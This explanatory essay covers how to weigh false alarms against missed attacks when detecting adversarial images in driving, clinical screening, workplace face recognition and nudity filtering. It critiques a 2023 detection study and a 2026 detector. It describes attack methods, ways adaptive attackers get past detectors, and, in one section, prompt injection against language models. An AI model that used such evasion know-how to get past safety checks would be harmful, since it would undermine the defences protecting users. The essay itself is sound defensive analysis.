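# How the costs of error should differ in driving, clinical screening, workplace face recognition and content filtering

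## How the two kinds of error are weighed

Computer vision software interprets images, usually with a neural network trained on labelled examples. Vision models misread some images by accident, and people can also alter images to cause this. An operator can add a detector, a second program that flags suspicious images, but the detector also makes errors. How much each error should count depends on what the image is used for.

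Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System based on a Secondary Classical Machine Learning Verification*, compared four uses. In driving, a car's cameras read road signs and detect people and vehicles ahead, and the car may steer or brake in response. In clinical screening, a model checks scans for signs of disease in people, most of whom do not have it. In workplace face recognition, a camera confirms an employee's identity to record attendance, open a door or unlock a work account. In content filtering, a model checks pictures for nudity so a service can blur, remove or report them.

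### Accidents and attacks

An ordinary mistake is a misreading of an image that nobody tampered with. An adversarial example, or attacked image, is one that somebody altered to make a vision model misread it, though a person would not. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the two and does not cover ordinary mistakes.

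An attacker can alter an image to fool a model by working out whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would push the model towards a wrong answer, then shifting every pixel a little in that direction. This requires access to the model's inner workings. Attackers without it can send the model test images and study the answers, or develop the attack on their own model, since an image that fools one model often fools others. The alteration can also be physical, such as stickers on a road sign or printed glasses frames.

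Alkhowaiter and colleagues argue that a successful attack usually does much more damage than an ordinary mistake, because accidental misreadings tend to be absurd enough to notice. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a red balloon is an obvious error, but a car that mistakes it for a speed-limit sign may drive into the junction. The argument fits targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer, better than untargeted ones, in which any wrong answer will do. Accidents can also cause dangerous confusions like the one with the speed-limit sign. An operator can record how errors differ in a cost matrix, a table that rates how serious it is to mistake each class for each other class.

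### Missed attacks, false alarms and the threshold

A detector scores each image, and the system flags those above a threshold. A missed attack is an attacked image that the system doesn't flag. A false alarm is an untampered image that the system flags, or a harmless situation that it acts on, as when a car brakes for a shadow. The detection rate is the share of attacked images that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of untampered images that it flags.

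Other fields use different terms for similar quantities. In medicine, sensitivity is the share of diseased people a test flags and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, so a test with 95% specificity has a false-alarm rate of 5%. In face recognition, a false match means accepting the wrong person's face, and a false non-match means rejecting the right person's.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A detector that flags everything catches every attack but has a false-alarm rate of 100%. Wan and Yang (2026) point out in *VoteAlign* that when an untampered image scores higher than an attacked one, a threshold high enough to clear the untampered image also lets the attack through. A better detector has less overlap between the scores of untampered and attacked images. Wan and Yang's detector caught 99.97% of attacks in their main test, with 27 false alarms per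 100,000 normal images. But any detection rate describes only the attacks tested. Vassilev and colleagues describe how the researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published detection methods.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the probability of an attack is p, given everything the detector has found in an image. The system can flag the image or let it pass. A false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed attack costs R units, so R is the cost ratio. The units need not be money. Elkan (2001) mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the standard treatment of the problem. We assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

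Letting the image pass costs R if it is an attack, which has probability p, and nothing otherwise. The expected cost is pR. Flagging it costs 1 if nobody tampered with it, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

1 − p < pR.

Adding p to both sides gives 1 < p(1 + R), and dividing by 1 + R gives

p > 1/(1 + R).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the two errors are equally bad (R = 1), the system should flag an image only when an attack is more likely than not. At R = 10 the break-even probability is 1/11, or about 9%. At R = 1,000 it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the system should flag even images that are almost certainly innocent. This is rational. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the loss would be so great if it were fraudulent.

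Cost ratios vary this much even within one field. In computer security, Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, suggest that missing ransomware may cost several orders of magnitude more than an analyst's time on a false alarm. For port scanning, in which an outsider probes a network for openings, they think the two errors may cost about the same, or the false alarm may cost more.

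### What the attack rate does

The probability p depends on both the image and the attack rate, which is the share of all incoming images that attackers have altered. If 10 out of a million images are attacked, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other images will, on average, catch 9.9 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. An image it flags therefore has only about a 1% chance of being an attack.

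A probability of 1% justifies acting on the flags only if the cost ratio R is above about 100. At a ratio of 1,000, the break-even probability is 0.1%, so acting on them is worthwhile. At a ratio of 10, the break-even probability is 9%, and the operator would do better to ignore the detector at this threshold.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small site where 2 in every 100,000 log records came from an intruder. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected, though he did not measure it, that by then nobody would react to an alarm. If staff learn from false alarms to ignore the system, the harm from those alarms includes the real attacks that staff later dismiss.

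A higher threshold may rescue a detector that raises too many alarms. Suppose that raising it in the example cuts the detection rate to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. The total cost per million images is the number of false alarms plus R times the number of missed attacks:

| Setting | False alarms | Missed attacks | Cheapest when R is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 10 | below about 11 |
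| High threshold | 100 | 1 | between about 11 and 1,000 |
| Low threshold | 1,000 | 0.1 | above about 1,000 |

Marwah and colleagues tested this way of choosing a threshold on five cybersecurity datasets and compared it with the usual practice of maximising the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Setting the threshold by cost reduced costs by 49% on average across the cost ratios they tried.

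A detector's score can mislead when read as a probability. If its developers trained it on a collection in which half the images were attacked, a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of attack only if half of all incoming images are attacked. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the probability for a different attack rate, assuming that attacked and untampered images each look the same as in training. At an attack rate of 10 in a million, the corrected probability is about 0.1%.

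Operators seldom know their attack rate. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, or about 2%. Those were the hard cases, so the rate among all incoming pages could be much lower. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring instead of calculating pixel changes, so a detection rate measured on laboratory attacks may be a poor guide to how well a detector catches such tricks.

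### When it pays to harden the model

An operator can also make the vision model harder to fool with altered images, usually by adding such images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that this generally makes the model less accurate on unaltered images.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017), from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a condition for when the exchange is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that somebody has manipulated a future image. The cost of hardening is the usefulness the model loses on images that nobody manipulates, and the benefit is the usefulness it gains on manipulated ones. On average, hardening gains q times the benefit and loses (1 − q) times the cost. It therefore pays only if

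benefit > (1 − q)/q × cost.

Suppose hardening lowers accuracy on untampered images from 99% to 98% and raises accuracy on attacked images from zero to 60%. The gain on each attacked image is then 60 times the loss on each untampered one. If all misreadings are equally harmful, hardening reduces total harm once more than 1/61 of images, or about 1.6%, are attacked. At 10 attacks per million images, there are 99,999 untampered images for every attacked one, so a misread attack would have to be about 1,700 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake before hardening reduced total harm.

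The condition is the break-even rule with the ratio of benefit to cost in place of R, except that q is the same for every image. A detector can confine its costs to images that look suspicious, whereas a hardened model loses some accuracy on all images. Since q may be unknown, the Software Engineering Institute recommends repeating the calculation over a range of values.

### Why no single policy suits every use

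In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simple setting, a manufacturer cannot find one balance between the two kinds of error that is best for every customer. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a language model has to read. The model can process a suspicious passage and risk obeying the attacker, or drop it and risk losing content that the user needed.

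In their proof, an ambiguous passage has a fixed probability, between 0 and 1, of being an attack. A filter should remove it if that probability is above the break-even point, which falls as obeying the attacker becomes more harmful and rises as losing the content becomes more harmful. If these harms differ enough between two users, the filter should remove the passage for one and keep it for the other, so a fixed policy that treats both the same way must be wrong for one of them. For example, an agent that moves money should drop text on weak evidence, while a translator should keep nearly all of it.

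Hermon and colleagues also tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defences on 1,168 examples. No combination did well at both resisting planted instructions and processing the planted text as content, as the task required. The model that dropped the least content resisted the instructions in only 47.8% of cases. The most secure defences resisted them in 99.3% of cases, but ignored the planted text altogether in more than a quarter of cases.

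These measurements were made on text and may not apply to images, but the proof applies to both because it doesn't depend on the type of input. A more accurate vision model would leave fewer ambiguous images, but an operator would still have to work out how much harm a missed attack does. The proof also assumes that there are only two choices, and real systems usually have others.

### What happens after a flag

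How much harm a false alarm does depends largely on the fallback, which is whatever happens after a flag: a second reader looks at the scan, the employee enters a PIN at the door, the car slows down, or the service blurs the picture. An employee whom the camera fails to recognise loses a few seconds if there is a keypad, and perhaps a morning's pay if there is not.

A fallback can also reduce the harm from a missed attack, but only if it covers images that the system did not flag. Alkhowaiter and colleagues assume this kind of fallback when they treat medical uses as more tolerant of attacks, because a physician usually checks the result anyway. A physician who saw only the flagged scans would not see the attacks that the detector missed.

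The simple derivation left out the cost of correct flags. Elkan warns against this mistake with the example of a bank that refuses a loan: the refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Similarly, a guard who checks a face at the door spends the same time on an impostor as on an employee. If the check costs $20 and admitting an impostor costs $1,000, the system should call the guard when the probability of an impostor exceeds 20/1,000, or 2%. The break-even rule gives the same answer if R is the net saving from a correct flag, $980, divided by the $20 cost of a false alarm.

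If a PIN costing 10 cents of the employee's time did the job equally well, the break-even probability would fall to 0.01%. A detector whose flags are right only 1% of the time would then be worth using with a PIN, but not with a guard. If the guard recognised only half of the impostors, the break-even probability for using a guard would double to 4%. Hermon and colleagues add that fallbacks delay users and give them extra work, and that some risk remains.

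## A 2023 study that set weights for all four uses

Alkhowaiter and colleagues gave each of the four uses its own numerical weights for right and wrong decisions, then used the weights to choose how strict a detector should be. The study is best read as a first statement of the idea, because the weights are the researchers' own judgement and some contradict the reasons given for them.

### One model checks another

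The system contains two models. The main one, ResNet-34, is a neural network with 34 layers that gives each image a single name. The other is a random forest, an older kind of model made of many decision trees. Each tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests on the image, such as whether a particular pixel is brighter than some value. The forest combines these predictions to rank the possible names.

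The system then takes the top k names from the forest's ranking and accepts the network's answer if it is among them. Otherwise, it flags the image as forged and gives no name. In the study's example, someone has altered a picture of a stop sign so that the network reads it as a speed limit of 70. The forest's top three names are stop, roundabout and no entry, so the system flags the image.

A small k is stricter because the network's answer is less likely to be on a short list. At k = 1, the two models must give the same answer. At k = 100, the list holds every class in the study's dataset, so the system never flags anything. Raising k therefore has the same effect as raising a detector's threshold.

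The researchers used a list because random forests are poor at naming pictures. They used CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, mostly animals and everyday objects. The network named 77.47% of the test images correctly, and the forest's list needed 22 names to include the right one about as often. Alkhowaiter and colleagues compare the arrangement to an army that checks its satellite messages against Morse code sent by radio. The radio carries much less information, but an enemy who has learned to tamper with the satellite link can't tamper with the radio in the same way.

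### Six outcomes and one total

The study sorted 10,000 test images into three groups. The network misread 22.54% of them without any interference, and these were the ordinary mistakes. The researchers then attacked the rest. Where the attack succeeded, the image went into the attacked group, and where it failed, the image counted as untampered and correctly read. The system can pass or flag an image from any group, which makes six outcomes, each with its own weight:

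| Outcome | Weight | Driving | Healthcare | Face recognition | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly read image passed (gain) | Ca | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary mistake flagged (gain) | Cb | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Attacked image flagged (gain) | Cc | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correctly read image flagged (cost) | Cd | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary mistake passed (cost) | Ce | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
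| Attacked image passed (cost) | Cf | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Flagging an ordinary mistake is technically a false alarm, but the study counts it as a good decision because the system withholds a wrong answer.

Let Na be the number of test images with the first outcome, Nb the number with the second, and so on. The study tries every k from 1 to 100 and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, which it calls the objective function:

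Cd·Nd + Ce·Ne + Cf·Nf − Ca·Na − Cb·Nb − Cc·Nc.

The researchers give a short reason for each set of weights. In driving, they think detecting an attack is more important than reading a normal sign correctly, and they set the weight for a missed attack far above the others because a missed attack could cause a serious accident. In healthcare, they expect the physician's check to catch most failures. For face recognition, they consider attendance checks and assume that employees will rarely try to exploit the system's errors. They describe attacks on a nudity filter that protects children as a medium risk, lower than in driving and higher than in face recognition.

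### What the weights imply

The six weights affect the choice of k only through three sums. The number of correctly read images in the test is fixed, so each one the system flags is one fewer that it passes. Flagging one adds the cost Cd and loses the gain Ca, which makes the total worse by Ca + Cd. Similarly, flagging an ordinary mistake improves the total by Cb + Ce, and flagging an attacked image improves it by Cc + Cf.

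Leave ordinary mistakes aside for a moment. The break-even rule then applies with a cost ratio R of (Cc + Cf)/(Ca + Cd), so flagging an image that has probability p of being an attack is worthwhile when

p > (Ca + Cd)/(Ca + Cc + Cd + Cf).

For driving, the break-even probability is 0.4/1.7, or about 0.24. The table below lists this probability for every use, along with the k chosen in the study under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step pixel-shifting attack described earlier.

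| Use | Correct image, Ca + Cd | Ordinary mistake, Cb + Ce | Attack, Cc + Cf | Break-even probability | Chosen k | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 1 | 81.14% |
| Face recognition | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 3 | 79.06% |
| Healthcare | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 5 | 77.66% |
| Nudity | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 14 | 70.14% |

The study weights a missed attack more heavily than a false alarm only for driving, and there by a factor of just 3.25. For the other three uses the ratio is between 0.30 and 0.36, so a false alarm counts as roughly three times as bad as a missed attack. An operator using the weights for any of these three uses should let some images pass even though they are more likely than not to be attacks.

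Healthcare and face recognition have the same break-even probability. The study splits the value of catching an attack differently between gain and cost (0.1 and 0.3 in healthcare, 0.2 and 0.2 in face recognition), but the sum is 0.4 in both, so the split makes no difference. The only other difference is the gain from flagging an ordinary mistake, which is 0.5 in healthcare and 0.6 in face recognition, and that must be why face recognition got the stricter setting. This is odd, because it means catching a misread face at an attendance clock is worth more than catching a misread scan.

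The weights for nudity don't match the description of it as a medium risk. A missed attack has a weight of 0.1, the lowest of the four uses, and the sum for attacks is also the lowest. Raising that weight to 0.2 would fix the mismatch by lowering the break-even probability to 0.71, just below that of face recognition. But the study doesn't show whether the number or the description should be corrected.

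The sums are also hard to reconcile with the study's general argument that a successful attack does much more damage than an ordinary mistake. In healthcare and face recognition, the system gains more from flagging an ordinary mistake than from flagging an attack.

The weights also leave out what the system does after it flags an image. A flagged image gets no label, so a car that flags a real stop sign has not read the sign. The study gives this error a cost of 0.1 in driving, the lowest of the four uses. That may be reasonable if the car slows down or checks a map, but not if it carries on as though there were no sign. A car that correctly flags an altered stop sign hasn't identified it as a stop sign either, so the benefit, which the study sets at 0.5, also depends on what the car does next.

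### Why three attacks gave the same answer

The researchers also ran three stronger attacks. DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that fools the network, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one. Under all three attacks, k was 1 for every use, and accuracy was about 90% whatever the weights.

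The reason is the mix of images in the test. FGSM succeeded 65.75% of the time. Leaving ordinary mistakes aside, attacked images therefore made up between 56% and 66% of the test, depending on whether the success rate is a share of all the images or only of those the network had read correctly. That is above the break-even probability for driving, so the driving weights favour flagging an image before the system consults the forest, and the strictest setting is best. It is below the break-even probability for the other three uses, so for them the system needs some evidence of an attack before it flags an image. A name's absence from a long list is stronger evidence than its absence from a short one, so these uses got a larger k.

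The stronger attacks succeeded between 98.64% and 99.92% of the time. At those rates, no more than about 140 of the 10,000 images were still untampered and correctly read, and at least 98% of the rest were attacks, again ignoring ordinary mistakes. Even the nudity weights then favour flagging, because there were hardly any good images left to flag by mistake and the weight on false alarms barely mattered.

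The study's figures are not entirely consistent. In another table, the network still reads 23% to 26% of images correctly after the stronger attacks, which would leave more than 2,200 good images. Attacks would then make up about 67% to 71% of the images, and the three more tolerant uses should get longer lists, as they did under FGSM. Choosing k = 1 for all four uses fits the higher success rates better.

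In the preprint, Alkhowaiter and colleagues explain the result by saying that the success rates are unrealistic, because real attackers don't know the model, its training data or its defences. This is fair, but it also applies to the FGSM test. A test in which more than half of the images are attacked gives the right k only for an operator who faces attacks at that rate.

Suppose instead that 1 image in 1,000 is attacked, and ignore ordinary mistakes. With the driving weights, even a detector that caught every attack would be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.3%. The forest is far less accurate than that. A list of 22 names omits the right one for about 23% of test images, and shorter lists omit it more often. The rate may be lower for images that the network reads correctly, which are probably easier for the forest too, but it would have to be more than 70 times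 lower. An operator could keep the study's method but count each attacked image in proportion to the real attack rate, which would usually give a much larger k.

### What the accuracy figures measure

All four uses had the same network, forest and pictures, and only the weights differed, so the accuracies in the table do not show that the detector works better for driving than for nudity. Accuracy counts every wrong decision equally, which is what the weights were meant to avoid. Accuracy was highest at k = 1 because most of the test images were attacks or ordinary mistakes, which a strict detector is right to flag.

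A good part of the accuracy came from flagging ordinary mistakes. Including them raised the reported accuracy from 62.81% to 81.14% for driving and from 60.08% to 70.14% for nudity. If these percentages are all shares of the full 10,000 images, the system flagged about 81% of ordinary mistakes at k = 1 and 45% at k = 14. (The same comparison gives 79.60% for face recognition, but the study reports 79.06% elsewhere.) Catching mistakes could be useful in itself, especially where attacks are rare.

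Alkhowaiter and colleagues also compared their detector with four earlier ones using AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 100 and a useless one 50. Against the three stronger attacks, the forest scored between 96 and 98 at k = 1, while the best score from any earlier detector was 94.58. Against FGSM, the forest did best at k = 22, scoring 94.17, just above an earlier detector's 93.65. The clean images in this comparison seem to be those that survived each attack. If so, the high scores against the stronger attacks are based on very few clean images.

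None of the CIFAR-100 pictures came from the four uses, so the results do not measure how often a random forest would recognise a road sign in the rain, a tumour or an employee. The method may also be hard to extend. The researchers say a random forest would struggle with ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. When they replaced ResNet-34 with a newer network that was 92.58% accurate, the detector's AUC against FGSM was 78.90 at k = 1 and 89.49 at k = 40, so the detector needed a longer list with the better network.

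The study also assigns each use a single cost for all missed attacks, whichever classes the system confuses. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign therefore has the same cost as mistaking one speed limit for another. A full cost matrix would give these two errors different costs.

### Whether a random forest can be fooled

The design works only if attacks on the neural network don't affect the random forest. In their June 2023 preprint, Alkhowaiter and colleagues proposed that most classical models, including random forests, are "immune" to adversarial attacks because they don't rely on neural networks. As evidence, they showed that the forest's accuracy was almost identical before and after all four attacks. In the journal version, published that July, they kept the hypothesis but conceded that attackers can fool a random forest, citing work on intrusion detection.

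The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the researchers calculated all of the alterations from the neural network and did not attack the forest itself. They tested only whether images made to fool the network also fool the forest.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues had already fooled tree models in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). A decision tree's answer stays the same until some pixel crosses one of the tree's cut-off values, and then it jumps, so an attacker can't work out which way to nudge each pixel by following a slope, as FGSM does with a neural network. The researchers found that this doesn't make tree models more robust than neural networks, though they noted that people might think it does. Using an attack that doesn't depend on slopes, they fooled models of 200 trees on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, with changes that looked like imperceptible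 noise. These were boosted trees, a close relative of the random forest in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, compared tree models with a neural network. They trained several kinds of model to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6, took 100 images that every model classified correctly, and looked for the smallest change to each image that would reverse each model's classification. The random forest misclassified only 0.2% of unaltered test images, about as few as the neural network. Yet the random forest and the boosted trees were the easiest models to fool on all four measures of the size of a change. The search was exact for trees but approximate for the neural network, so it may have missed smaller changes that would fool the network. However, the trees were also easier to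 fool than other models for which the search was exact.

An exact search is slow, but later methods are much faster. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) start from an altered image that already fools the model and bring it closer to the original step by step, each time changing the path through only one tree. On a large boosted model for handwritten digits, this took about a quarter of a second per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact method, and the alterations were about twice as large as the smallest possible. The attacker needs full access to the trees. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) speeds up the search further for attackers who want many altered inputs, using the fact that successful attacks on a given model tend to change the same few features.

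The choice of attack can make a tree model look much safer than it is. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested tree models on security data, such as the features of web addresses, rather than on images. One attack estimates the slope of the model's output by changing each feature slightly. Against boosted trees that detect phishing pages, it lowered accuracy only from 98.1% to an average of 98.0% over a range of attack strengths. Another attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, lowered the average to 36.2%. On a network-traffic dataset, the same random search reduced a random forest's accuracy from 96.4% to almost zero.

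Images altered to fool one kind of model can also fool decision trees. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested a single decision tree on digits altered to fool various models. It misread between 47% and 89% of them, depending on which model they were made for. Papernot and colleagues' version of FGSM shifted each pixel by 25% of the full brightness range, compared with 0.7% in the 2023 test. A forest of many trees may also be steadier than one tree. The two results are compatible, as the forest in the 2023 study may have held up because the changes were tiny.

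An operator can harden a tree model, but this may protect it against only some kinds of attack. When Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on millions of altered images of digits, an attacker had to change many more pixels to fool them, but the trees became easier to fool with small changes spread over the whole image.

An attacker who knew about the forest might not have to fool it. The study assumed that attackers know the neural network and know that some detector exists, but not which one. If they knew it was a forest, they could train a similar one, see which names it lists for an image, and alter the image so that the network picks one of the wrong names on the list. Small alterations hardly affect the forest, so that name would probably still be on its list and the system would accept it. In the stop-sign example, an attacker could pass the sign off as a roundabout but not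 as a speed limit. At k = 14, the setting chosen for nudity, the attacker would always have at least 13 wrong names to choose from, but at k = 1 there would be none unless the forest's first guess was wrong.

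## A 2026 detector built for few false alarms

The random forest in the 2023 study would flag far too many untampered images for an operator who is rarely attacked. Wan and Yang designed VoteAlign, released in November 2026, for that kind of operator. But their tests did not include attackers who adapt to the detector, and such attackers have beaten many earlier detectors.

### How VoteAlign reaches a decision

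VoteAlign is a detector that protects CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. CLIP processes each picture in 12 stages, and VoteAlign uses the numbers CLIP already produces during these stages, so it adds only 2.6 milliseconds per picture.

Three small models, called heads, each turn these numbers into a score for how suspicious the picture looks. One is a small neural network that uses the numbers from stages 4, 8 and 12. Another takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the same stages, and the third is a neural network that uses only those from stage 12. Wan and Yang trained the heads on 8,000 pairs of pictures, each an original and its attacked copy. They trained two of the heads further on the 1% of untampered pictures that scored as most suspicious, because those cause false alarms.

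VoteAlign puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. If the average is above the threshold, a second check reuses the numbers from CLIP to determine which side of a fixed boundary between attacked and untampered pictures they fall on. The system raises an alarm only if both tests indicate an attack, so the second check can only cancel alarms.

No threshold can separate attacks from untampered pictures that score higher than they do. The second check helps with these pictures because it uses information that is lost in the average. When Wan and Yang retrained the detector ten times, the check on average cut false alarms from about 77 to 29 per 100,000 pictures, while missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

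### A ceiling on false alarms

Wan and Yang set the threshold by Neyman–Pearson calibration, named after two statisticians who studied how to keep one kind of error below a limit while minimizing the other. The operator chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and the method uses only untampered pictures to find a threshold that stays within it.

The ceiling on the false-alarm rate was 0.1%, and there were 50,000 calibration pictures. If the threshold were simply the score that 50 of them exceed, the true false-alarm rate would be above 0.1% about half the time, because the sample may happen to contain too few suspicious-looking pictures. The method therefore raises the threshold until the chance of breaking the ceiling is at most 5%.

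There is a score that exactly 0.1% of all untampered pictures exceed. In a random calibration sample of 50,000 untampered pictures, an average of 50 will exceed it, and the chance that 38 or fewer do is just under 5%. So if the operator sets the threshold at the score that only 38 calibration pictures exceed, the chance that the false-alarm rate is above 0.1% is less than 5%. The second check can only remove alarms, so the ceiling still holds for the whole system.

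A lower ceiling on the false-alarm rate requires more calibration pictures. For a ceiling of one in 1,000, even a threshold above every calibration score gives 95% confidence only with at least 2,995 pictures, the smallest n for which 0.999^n is at most 0.05. A ceiling of one in a million would require about 3 million.

The method requires neither the attack rate nor the cost ratio, but the operator still has to choose a ceiling, and that choice depends on the costs of error.

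The guarantee also assumes that future pictures resemble the calibration pictures. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) calibrated a detector on general pictures for a false-alarm rate of 2%, then tested it on medical images. In the basic version's worst case, the published figures imply that it flagged 41 of 100 untampered images. A version that combined signals from three layers of the model flagged 13. Recalibrating on untampered pictures from each new setting can fix this. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) did so and brought their detector's false-alarm rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, against a target of 5%.

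### What the tests found

In the main test, PGD, the many-step attack from the 2023 study, fooled CLIP on 3,066 pictures. VoteAlign caught all but one of these attacks, or 99.97%, and wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 untampered pictures. The best competing method, Test-Time Padding (TTP), adds a border to each picture to help expose an attack. It missed 136 attacks, for a detection rate of 95.56%, and raised 89 false alarms. Wan and Yang estimate with 95% confidence that VoteAlign's false-alarm rate is below 0.0372%.

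Judging a detector requires both figures. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examined a well-known detector from 2018 and found that its original test set contained only attacked images, so the test could not have revealed false alarms.

Wan and Yang also tested four other attacks without changing the threshold. VoteAlign did worst against APGD-DLR, catching 99.48% and missing 16 attacked pictures, while TTP missed 1,251. An attacker can try several attacks on the same picture, so Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, proposed counting a picture as protected only if the detector catches every attack on it. By that standard, VoteAlign would score at most about 99.5%.

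The pictures were everyday photographs. Wan and Yang also tested 2,000 untampered pictures each of food, satellite views and textures, with a looser limit of 0.5% on false alarms. VoteAlign raised five false alarms on the textures and none on the others. These sets are too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.027%, and none of them contained road signs, medical scans, employees' faces or nudity.

### From error rates to costs

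Let q be the attack rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. For each incoming image, the system raises a correct alarm with probability qD and a false one with probability (1 − q)F. If a correct alarm saves R units and a false one costs 1, acting on alarms pays when

R > (1 − q)F / (qD).

This is the break-even rule applied to all alarms together. With VoteAlign's rates, it gives the following cost ratios:

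| Attack rate | Share of VoteAlign's alarms that are real | Ratio needed for VoteAlign | Ratio needed for TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 79% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.6% | 27 | 93 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.4% | 270 | 930 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.04% | 2,700 | 9,300 |

If 1 image in 1,000 is attacked, VoteAlign is worth using even when a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed attack. If 1 in 10 million is attacked, a missed attack has to be at least about 2,700 times as bad as a false alarm for VoteAlign to be worth using.

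The 2023 weights for driving are 1.3 for each attack caught and 0.4 for each false alarm, a ratio of 3.25. An operator who used them would ignore VoteAlign's alarms if 1 in 100,000 images were attacked. Out of 10 million images, the detector would catch nearly all of the 100 attacks, for a gain of about 130, but it would also raise about 2,700 false alarms, for a loss of about 1,080. With these weights, using the detector is worthwhile only if more than about 1 image in 12,000 is attacked.

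The problem is probably the weights given to the two kinds of error. If a false alarm makes a car slow down briefly and a missed attack can cause a crash, it is easy to justify weighting the missed attack well over 27 times as heavily. But a camera that classified ten images a second would still raise about ten false alarms an hour, if each image had the same independent chance of triggering one.

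The version that catches the most attacks doesn't always have the lowest cost of errors. When Wan and Yang used only the head that reads CLIP's last stage and the second check, false alarms fell from 27 to 8 per 100,000, but detection also fell, to 98.71%. At an attack rate of 1 in 100,000, the full system's extra detection is worth its extra false alarms only if the cost ratio is above about 1,500. Between about 8 and 1,500, the single head's errors cost less.

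### Attackers who aim at the detector

Wan and Yang acknowledge that all these figures come from attacks designed to fool CLIP, with no attempt to get past VoteAlign. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and looks for an image that fools both CLIP and VoteAlign. Such attacks can greatly reduce the detection rate, but they don't affect the false-alarm rate, which depends only on untampered images.

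Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Two of the ten had caught about 98% of attacks on pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker wasn't trying to evade detection. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade those two detectors, every attack succeeded.

A proof in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reason to doubt very strong claims about detectors. Suppose a detector is reliable against any change up to size d, meaning that it accepts the original picture and names it correctly, and either flags or correctly names every altered version. If an attacker makes a change of at most d/2 and the detector flags the result, the defender can search all pictures within d/2 of the altered one for one that the detector accepts. At least one must exist, because the original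 is in that range. Any accepted picture in that range is at most d from the original, so the detector must have named it correctly.

The defender has therefore recovered the right answer as well as noticing the attack. The search is far too slow to use, but it shows that a detector reliable up to size d can be turned into a classifier reliable up to d/2. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied classifiers much better than any that existed. One detector's claimed results implied 75% accuracy under attack, while the best known classifier reached 30%. The main reason was that most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks and assumed that the results would hold for all attacks.

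More recent detectors also do much worse against adaptive attackers. Yun and colleagues reported an AUC of 99.99 against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. When they attacked the detector as well, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the classifier resisted the attack or the detector caught it for only 21% to 23% of images. With a hardened classifier, the share rose to 93%, though this excludes images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack.

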